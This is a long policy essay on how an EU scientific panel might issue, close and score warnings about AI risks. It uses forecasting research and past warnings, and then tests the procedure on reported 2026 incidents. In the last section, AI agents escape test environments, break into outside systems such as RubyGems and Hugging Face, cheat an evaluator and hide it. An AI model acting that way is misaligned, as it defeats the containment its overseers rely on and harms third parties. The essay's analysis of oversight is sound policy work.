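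Survey results conflict on whether people are less likely to act on warnings where false alarms are more common. Joseph Trainor and colleagues found in 2015 that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter, although their impressions of how often warnings were false did not match the records. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found no link between a county's false-alarm ratio and whether residents took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act. Both surveys rely on people's own accounts of their behavior, which may differ from what they do when a siren sounds.

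An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, also from 2015, comes closer to an official's job. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly lowering the share of false alarms did not significantly change how often they followed the advice or how well they decided, though a very high share led to worse decisions. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when they were also given the probability of freezing.

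These studies suggest that false alarms do some damage, but people tolerate quite a lot of them. A panel whose alerts were right 30% of the time would have a false-alarm ratio of 70%, slightly lower than that of tornado warnings.

The comparison is only partly reassuring. Officials at the AI Office have time to read the panel's reasons, and they can see that an alert was sensible even if it turned out wrong. But a false tornado warning keeps a family in the basement for half an hour, while a false alert about AI could delay a product for weeks and embarrass whoever ordered the delay. Officials will also receive few alerts, so the first one may shape their opinion of the panel for years. The finding most likely to carry over is that stating a probability helps, because readers then know in advance that the warning may well be wrong.

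### The 2009 influenza pandemic

The dispute over swine flu is closer to an AI panel's position because it involved expert advisers and governments. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 June 2009. By the time it declared the pandemic over in August 2010, laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths. France had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and used only a small fraction.

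The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, accused health authorities in June 2010 of wasting public money and causing unjustified fear. The same month, an investigation in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that some experts who had written WHO guidance had been paid by companies that made flu drugs and vaccines. The WHO had also kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, which made the suspicions harder to answer.

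In 2011 an independent review led by Harvey Fineberg, an American public-health expert, found no evidence of wrongdoing but criticised the secrecy and the WHO's failure to assess severity consistently. The WHO's six-phase scale measured how far a virus had spread, not how many people it was likely to kill, but many people took the highest phase to mean a catastrophe.

So the WHO was right that a new virus was spreading around the world, but many readers thought it had warned them of something much worse. However, a 2012 study in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* estimated that the virus killed about 284,000 people, some 15 times the confirmed number, and that most of them were under 65. That total is near the low end of what the WHO now estimates for ordinary flu in a year, but ordinary flu kills mainly older people.

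An alert about an AI model can go wrong in the same way if it reports a capability and readers assume a disaster will follow. If the panel gave separate probabilities for the capability and for serious harm, as in the model alert, it could later be judged right about one and wrong about the other.

Criticism can also change how an organisation issues warnings. The WHO waited until August 2014 to declare an emergency over Ebola in West Africa, more than four months after Guinea had reported the outbreak. Some public-health experts suspect that criticism over swine flu had made it too cautious. This is hard to prove, because officials also worried about the economic damage a declaration would cause.

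### AI warnings old enough to judge

Four well-known warnings about AI have now had enough time to come true. They show how hard it is to score a warning fairly, but their success rate means little because they are not a random sample.

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote text, because it feared that people would use it for spam, impersonation and fake news. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay probably didn't prevent much, since two computer science graduates had published their own copy in August and no wave of misuse followed. The warning was a false alarm about GPT-2, though it did little harm. It was a better warning about where the technology was going, since OpenAI reported in 2024 that five covert propaganda campaigns had used its newer models, although they had not gained much of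 an audience.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 researchers, considered threats that were plausible within five years. Two of the researchers, Brundage and Ó hÉigeartaigh, are now on the EU Scientific Panel. The group expected criminals to imitate people's voices, and in 2019 news reports described a British energy company that had lost about €220,000 to a caller who apparently used a cloned voice. They also expected AI to automate much of the work of hacking, but that took longer than five years. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-backed group had used its model Claude for most of the work in attacks on about thirty organisations. The report got the direction right, and its early timing on hacking is hard to count as an error because the researchers wrote about what was plausible and did not claim that any of it would happen by 2023.

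Warnings about elections did worse. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey of about 1,500 experts, who ranked false information, including AI fakes, as the most severe global risk for the next two years. Britain's Alan Turing Institute later found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that had gone viral during that year's British, French and European elections, and no evidence that they had changed a result. The experts probably overestimated how much fakes would matter in those elections. Technology companies had promised to fight fakes, which may have helped a little, but anyone could download the tools to make them.

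Warnings about biological weapons are the hardest to judge. In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the US Senate there was a substantial risk that AI would enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks within two to three years. That period ended in July 2026 without any publicly known attack of this kind. But his warning was about what models would be able to do, and in May 2025 Anthropic added stricter safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model had reached a dangerous level of capability. Models may have lacked the capability, the safeguards may have worked, or nobody may have tried, so it would be unfair to call the warning either a success or a false alarm.

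None of these warnings included a probability, so nobody can calculate how accurate they were.

### How to close an alert

The ESRB has never formally closed its 2022 warning, which is still listed on its *Warnings* page with no note on whether the danger has passed. The body that issued a warning has little to lose by leaving it open, and withdrawing it invites questions, so warnings tend to stay open. But readers then cannot tell which warnings still matter, and a company may remain under restrictions that are no longer justified.

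Other authorities put expiry dates on their warnings and advice. In 2011 the United States replaced its coloured terrorism scale with alerts that end on a set date unless the government extends them. Under the International Health Regulations, the WHO's temporary emergency advice expires after three months unless the WHO renews it.

Article 18 of the European Commission's Implementing Regulation requires the AI Office's secure system to let users send, withdraw, correct and modify alerts. The regulation does not specify who may withdraw an alert, how many votes it takes or whether anyone must tell the public. If withdrawal also needed 31 votes, a mistaken alert could stay open because too few members voted.

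The panel's rules of procedure may add detail on alerts, so the panel could use them to settle how alerts expire and how they are corrected or withdrawn. A sensible rule would give every alert a review date no more than three months away, and the alert would lapse unless a majority of those voting renewed it. The chair could correct a factual error at once, and a majority of those voting could withdraw the whole alert at any time. Corrections should go to everyone who received the original alert, and if the panel published a summary, it should publish the correction in the same place.

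It also matters what the panel calls the ending. Because the AI Office closes any alert it does not act on, the word "closed" reveals nothing about whether the danger was real. A public record could use five labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Corrected | A fact was wrong, but the panel still has the concern |
| Withdrawn | The evidence no longer supports the alert |
| Resolved | The danger was real, and someone removed it |
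| Expired | The review date passed, and the panel did not renew the alert |
| Closed by the AI Office | The Office decided not to act, whatever the panel thinks |

The panel will be tempted to label mistaken alerts "resolved". To use that label, it should have to name the action that removed the danger, such as a repair or a restriction, and cite a test from before that action showing that the danger existed.

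### Scoring a series of warnings

The panel's warnings can be scored as a series, although a single warning at 30% cannot be proved wrong, because the panel has said that the event will probably not happen. If three of ten warnings at 30% come true, the panel is well calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as it says they will. A newspaper could truthfully report that seven of the ten warnings had failed, even though the panel had told everyone to expect that many.

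The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each forecast, take the probability p and subtract the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then square the difference and average the results:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. For the ten warnings, the score is

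[3 × (0.3 − 1)² + 7 × (0.3 − 0)²] / 10 = (1.47 + 0.63) / 10 = 0.21

A sceptic who gave each of the same ten events a 5% chance would have been close to right seven times, but would score worse:

[3 × (0.05 − 1)² + 7 × (0.05 − 0)²] / 10 ≈ 0.27

Squaring punishes the sceptic heavily for the three events that happened. An alarmist who was certain every time would score 0.70.

A panel needs more than good calibration to be useful. Suppose a second panel gives 60% to five of the ten cases, including the three that come true, and 0% to the others. It is also perfectly calibrated, but it has a better Brier score, 0.12, because it does more to separate the dangerous cases from the harmless ones. The score also does not account for costs. On the earlier figures, the ten warnings would save three times what they cost, even though seven were false alarms.

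Ten warnings are too few for a firm verdict on a panel. If each warning had a 30% chance of coming true, as the panel said, one or none of the ten would come true about 15% of the time, and the panel would look alarmist. If the real chance were only 15%, three or more would still come true about 18% of the time. In the earlier single-test example, the panel raised 5.4 alarms in ten years, so it would need more than 18 years to raise ten.

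The panel can build a record faster by also forecasting smaller events that it can check within months. Before each quarter, members could estimate the chance that a new model will finish a given attack simulation, or that a competitor will match a result within 60 days. Anthropic's estimate of how long competitors would need to match Mythos Preview was such a forecast, and anyone could score it within weeks. Ten questions a quarter would produce 40 scores a year. Good scores would not prove that the panel can judge rare disasters, but members who are badly wrong about test results deserve less trust when they forecast a catastrophe.

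The record should include quarters without an alert and proposed alerts that didn't get enough votes, with the members' median probability each time. Without these entries, the record could show false alarms but not missed events, and the panel could improve its score by warning less.

Prevention is still a problem for the score. Suppose that in two of the seven failed cases, the warning led a company to fix a real danger. If those count as events that would otherwise have happened, the panel's score worsens from 0.21 to 0.29, because it should have been more worried. The sceptic's score worsens more, from 0.27 to 0.45. The panel does better either way, but in a closer contest, the classification of two cases could decide the result. The panel should write down beforehand what evidence would count as prevention, and ask people outside both the panel and the AI Office to classify the cases.

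## The procedure tested on the 2026 loss-of-control incidents

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents at several companies got out of their test environments and into the computers of other organisations. People in the field call these loss-of-control incidents. The UN Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. People eventually stopped these agents, but the agents had escaped their constraints for a time.

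Both panels responded within a few months. Their members had only recently been appointed, so it would be unfair to expect polished work. Still, the incidents and the panels' responses are the closest thing so far to a real test of the procedure.

### What happened, and who could see it

The earliest known case is from May, when OpenAI agents got into RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that nobody could open a new account on the site for four days from 12 May, and that its operator deleted over 500 malicious files. OpenAI confirmed its agents' role only in September. It said the agents had used the site to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

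In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

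Other developers had similar cases. Anthropic first reported that Claude had attacked three organisations during tests, and by late September it had reported four cases. On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Google said the model had mistaken them for part of the test. That is a different failure from knowingly breaking a rule, but the effect on the companies was the same.

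| Date in 2026 | What the public knew | What only the companies could see |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | RubyGems stops new registrations | The agents involved belong to OpenAI |
| 18 June | Nothing | An OpenAI model enters an Australian Medicare portal |
| 1 July | The UN Panel warns in general terms that agents may break instructions | Records of the RubyGems and Medicare cases |
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | Records of the RubyGems and Medicare cases |
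| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report on Hugging Face | OpenAI has known about Medicare since mid-August |
| 12 September | OpenAI has confirmed the RubyGems case | OpenAI emailed the Australian government about Medicare two days earlier |
| 18 September | Google discloses its incident | Any cases not yet found or disclosed |
| 14 October | The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic become public | The companies' answers |

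OpenAI may not have understood everything in the right-hand column at the time, since it found the Medicare breach about eight weeks late. But Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, reports that OpenAI's team noticed unusual communication between agents in May and let the training continue. If that is right, an outsider with access to the activity records could have asked about it two months before the Hugging Face break-in.

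Companies chose to release nearly everything the public learned about these cases. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide what, when and how to report after such incidents.

### The UN Panel's warning in July and its brief in September

The UN Panel came closest to warning in advance. In its preliminary report of 1 July, the panel said that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions, and that evidence of them doing so was accumulating, according to Global Issues' *'The science is here'* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in later that month. The panel deserves some credit, but the passage was one item in a broad assessment and gave no model, date or probability, so no regulator could have acted on it.

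The panel then published its first thematic brief on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's disclosure. The General Assembly's wording had left open whether the panel could issue a brief on its own in the middle of the year, and this brief showed that in practice it could. The panel saved time by releasing an "advance unedited version", which it can correct later. An AI panel with an urgent concern could do the same.

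The brief is about OpenAI and Hugging Face. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the summary that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published with it, describes agents that got around network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The panel drew on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research.

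The main finding of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is that greater capability can help a misaligned system (one whose goals conflict with what people intended) find loopholes and conceal what it does. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), acknowledges neglected cybersecurity as the obvious lesson but treats current training methods as the graver concern, because they can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly violate safety instructions. The panel also found that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern, which is a good argument for having an international panel.

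The panel declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. It added that this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. It reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, but made no recommendations.

The UN Panel made no recommendations because governments asked for advice that does not prescribe, but that mandate does not explain why it gave no probability. The panel was right that no reliable estimate existed, but it could have published the range of its 40 members' estimates, labelled as judgements. A minister could have seen from even a wide range whether the members were thinking of 1% or 30%. The press release uses stronger language than its numbers support, including the claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

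### Critics, ambassadors and chief executives

The sharpest public criticism came from Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. In their view, agents take harmful shortcuts when a company gives them a fixed goal, blocks the legitimate routes to it and enforces its rules weakly. They think calling this misalignment presents a company's failure as a technical puzzle and draws attention away from legal liability. They also object that the panel is opaque and that it treated the agents' written reasoning as if it revealed motives, despite a disclaimer in the brief.

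They have a point about responsibility, because a reader who learns that "agents escaped" may forget that people decided what those agents could reach. But both explanations can be true, since a company can be negligent in testing a model that also breaks its instructions. The brief mentions both poor security and liability. The explanation matters more when someone has to decide what to request. If poor isolation caused the break-in, a regulator should ask for better isolation, which a company can provide in weeks. If training caused it, better isolation would only delay another break-in.

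Two days after the brief, the UN Security Council met to discuss the risk of losing control of advanced AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France called the meeting, and the speakers included Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. This was an unusually senior audience for a panel whose advice nobody has to answer. But the brief probably did not prompt the meeting, because the incidents were already major news and a Council meeting takes time to arrange.

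Bengio went further than his panel's brief, which had avoided both a forecast and a recommendation. He told ambassadors that "the dangers are real and imminent" and called for a licensing system for the most advanced models. He was free to give his own opinion, but because he co-chaired the UN panel, many listeners would have assumed that all 40 members agreed. A panel needs a rule to prevent this confusion, and the simplest is that a chair who goes beyond the agreed text says so in the same sentence.

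### What the EU Scientific Panel did

Most of the visible activity in Brussels came from the Commission. OECD's *EU Warns of Security Risks as AI Systems Escape Test Environments* (2026) records that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, spoke publicly about the escapes in late August. On 29 August she confirmed that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information. More than 30 developers received them. According to Soares, the questions covered security, independent testing and how models are monitored after release.

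The EU Scientific Panel held a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, 68 days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The European Commission lists the meeting's subjects as the incidents, whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.

Since that meeting, the panel has contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission, the requests covered every breach of containment, any effect on the EU, and what each company had changed in its risk assessment and security as a result. These are good questions because asking about every breach keeps a company from choosing which ones to report, and asking about changes tests whether it learned anything.

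The exact date of these requests is less clear. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) repeats Euronews' report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. If the requests included the panel's questions, its 60 members, who have other jobs, wrote them within five days of the meeting, which is fast. But the requests Virkkunen described in Dublin closely match the August round, so the panel's questions may have gone out later.

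The panel met again on 23 November, in person for the first time, and discussed the scope of its early work.

No public document shows that the panel has issued a qualified alert. The Commission's notice of 25 November on the panel's work does not mention one. Nor does the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026), although the board of member states discussed incidents on 18 November and heard from the panel's chair. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" about the incidents.

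So there has very probably been no alert. It is impossible to be certain, because an alert could stay unpublished.

### Whether the AI Act covers a model under test

Virkkunen thinks the existing rules are enough. In *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (Dunya News, 2026), a Reuters report from the day of the special meeting, she argues that the AI Act covers a model's entire lifecycle and that lawmakers prepared for new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. The Commission told Soares that developers' duties last from the start of the main training run until the model is retired.

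The opposing argument starts from the Act's exclusion of research models not yet on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places a product on the market. He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. Huxiu's commentary argues that the Act's duties on testing, security and incident reports all depend on that moment, and that the OpenAI models had not reached it.

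Herbosch (2026), a member of the EU Scientific Panel, concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report on the Hugging Face incident but may not require one for future incidents.

OpenAI's conduct also suggests that the reporting duty is unclear. OpenAI filed a serious incident report that it may not have been required to file, according to an article on a training company's website (Hennis, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). It filed none about RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

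The Commission's reading is reasonable for a model that a company later sells, since the buyer inherits whatever went wrong in training, but it is much harder to defend for a model that never leaves the company. Virkkunen may still be right, because a court could prefer the reading that makes the law effective. But legal coverage does not guarantee that an incident is reported, and the AI Office received no report on RubyGems.

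Fines would not settle the matter quickly either, because a company facing one would have good reason to test the exemption in court. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission could open formal proceedings in December or January and fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

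An alert could avoid most of this argument by naming a model that is already on sale. The panel would need reason to suspect that this model posed a concrete risk, but would not have to claim that it had escaped. The escape of a closely related model, trained in a similar way, is such a reason. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, in which they promised to reassess risks after serious incidents. The panel could ask for those reassessments without first deciding what the law says about prototypes.

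### When an alert would have been justified

The panel could not have sent a warning in May because it did not exist yet. It existed on 1 July, but the public evidence was about agents in general and did not implicate any particular company.

After OpenAI disclosed the break-in in July, the spread of damage was the only one of the four links between a capability and harm that remained uncertain. Developers throughout Europe use Hugging Face, so there was reason to suspect a risk at Union level, although nobody outside the companies knew whether anything in the EU had been harmed.

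The Act requires reason to suspect a concrete risk, not proof of one, so an alert on that ground was justified from that point. An alert on the other ground, that a model belongs in the strictest category, would have achieved nothing because OpenAI's leading models were almost certainly in that category already.

The practical starting date was Monday 3 August, the day after the AI Office's powers took effect. The decision procedure outlined earlier takes about a week, so the alert could have gone out on 10 August. The AI Office would then have had until 24 August to act or close the file, unless it paused the deadline by asking its own questions. That is about seven weeks before the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic became public.

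| Date | Case for an alert | Suitable request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Weak, because the evidence names no model | None |
| 3 August | Sufficient, because one company has disclosed a real break-in | Questions about all escapes and their effect on the EU |
| 12 September | Strong, because OpenAI has confirmed an earlier case | Limits on risky tests |
| 18 September | Very strong, because three developers have reported cases | The same limits for all three |

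The August alert should have been at the lowest of the three warning levels. In it, the panel would have asked the AI Office to obtain from OpenAI, within two weeks, a list of every known escape since the start of the year, the models involved and any effect on the EU. The panel would also have asked which models on sale had been through similar training. In the earlier example, a confidential question was worth asking at a probability of only 1%. The probability that OpenAI had more to disclose was surely higher than that, and the RubyGems and Medicare incidents later showed that it did.

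By mid-September the middle level was justified. The panel could have asked the AI Office to seek a pause in cyber tests with weakened safeguards, unless independent testers had confirmed that the agents could not reach the internet. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, raised a similar idea with Soares, that regulators might restrict internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. He also warned that a company can respond to a regulator by shutting down one model and using another, so the request should cover the kind of test as well as the named model.

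This timetable relies on hindsight and on the assumption that 31 members would have voted in favour in the first half of August. The panel was two months old, and its rules of procedure are still not public. Members may also have reasonably believed that OpenAI was cooperating and that the AI Office needed no prompting.

### Whether the quiet route was enough

The panel can make a good case for what it did. It helped get detailed questions to two of the most important companies without a formal vote. The Commission does not need an alert to use its powers. If the panel had issued its first alert about models that the Act may not cover, a challenge could have damaged the procedure for years. If the Commission opens formal proceedings, the panel will have contributed to the strongest action available without issuing an alert.

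The main objections to contributing questions instead of issuing an alert are that it was slower and left less of a record. An alert in August would have triggered a two-week deadline, but the panel's special meeting did not take place until October. An alert also includes a vote, reasons and a date. With contributed questions, outsiders can't tell which ones came from the panel, which ones the AI Office dropped, or whether any member wanted to go further. The companies have replied, but the public does not know what they wrote.

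A public alert would have had limited power to force a response, because the AI Office could have closed it without giving reasons. Publishing it would have made it more awkward for the Office to stay silent. It would have done less to inform people, because the break-in was already in the news, but other organisations could have learned from it what to look for in their own records.

The panel should probably have sent a short, confidential alert in August and published a summary in September. An alert would have had few downsides, and members could still have helped with the AI Office's questions. But the benefit may have been small. If the August requests to OpenAI already covered its escapes, as Huxiu's commentary suggests, the alert would have saved only a few days. If those requests were general, it could have saved up to seven weeks.

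The Commission could settle part of this by publishing the dates and subjects of both sets of requests, along with the questions that the AI Office had drafted before 9 October and those that the panel added. The quiet route worked well if the panel's questions brought out facts that the AI Office had not thought to seek. If the final requests were much the same as the drafts, the panel contributed little. A record of whether any member proposed an alert, and of the members' probability estimates at the time, would show whether the panel rejected an alert or never considered one.

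The companies' replies contain the most important evidence. If they describe an escape between late August and mid-October that better isolation would have prevented, the delay did harm. If they show that both companies had already changed their tests by August, an earlier alert would have improved the record but probably wouldn't have made anyone safer.
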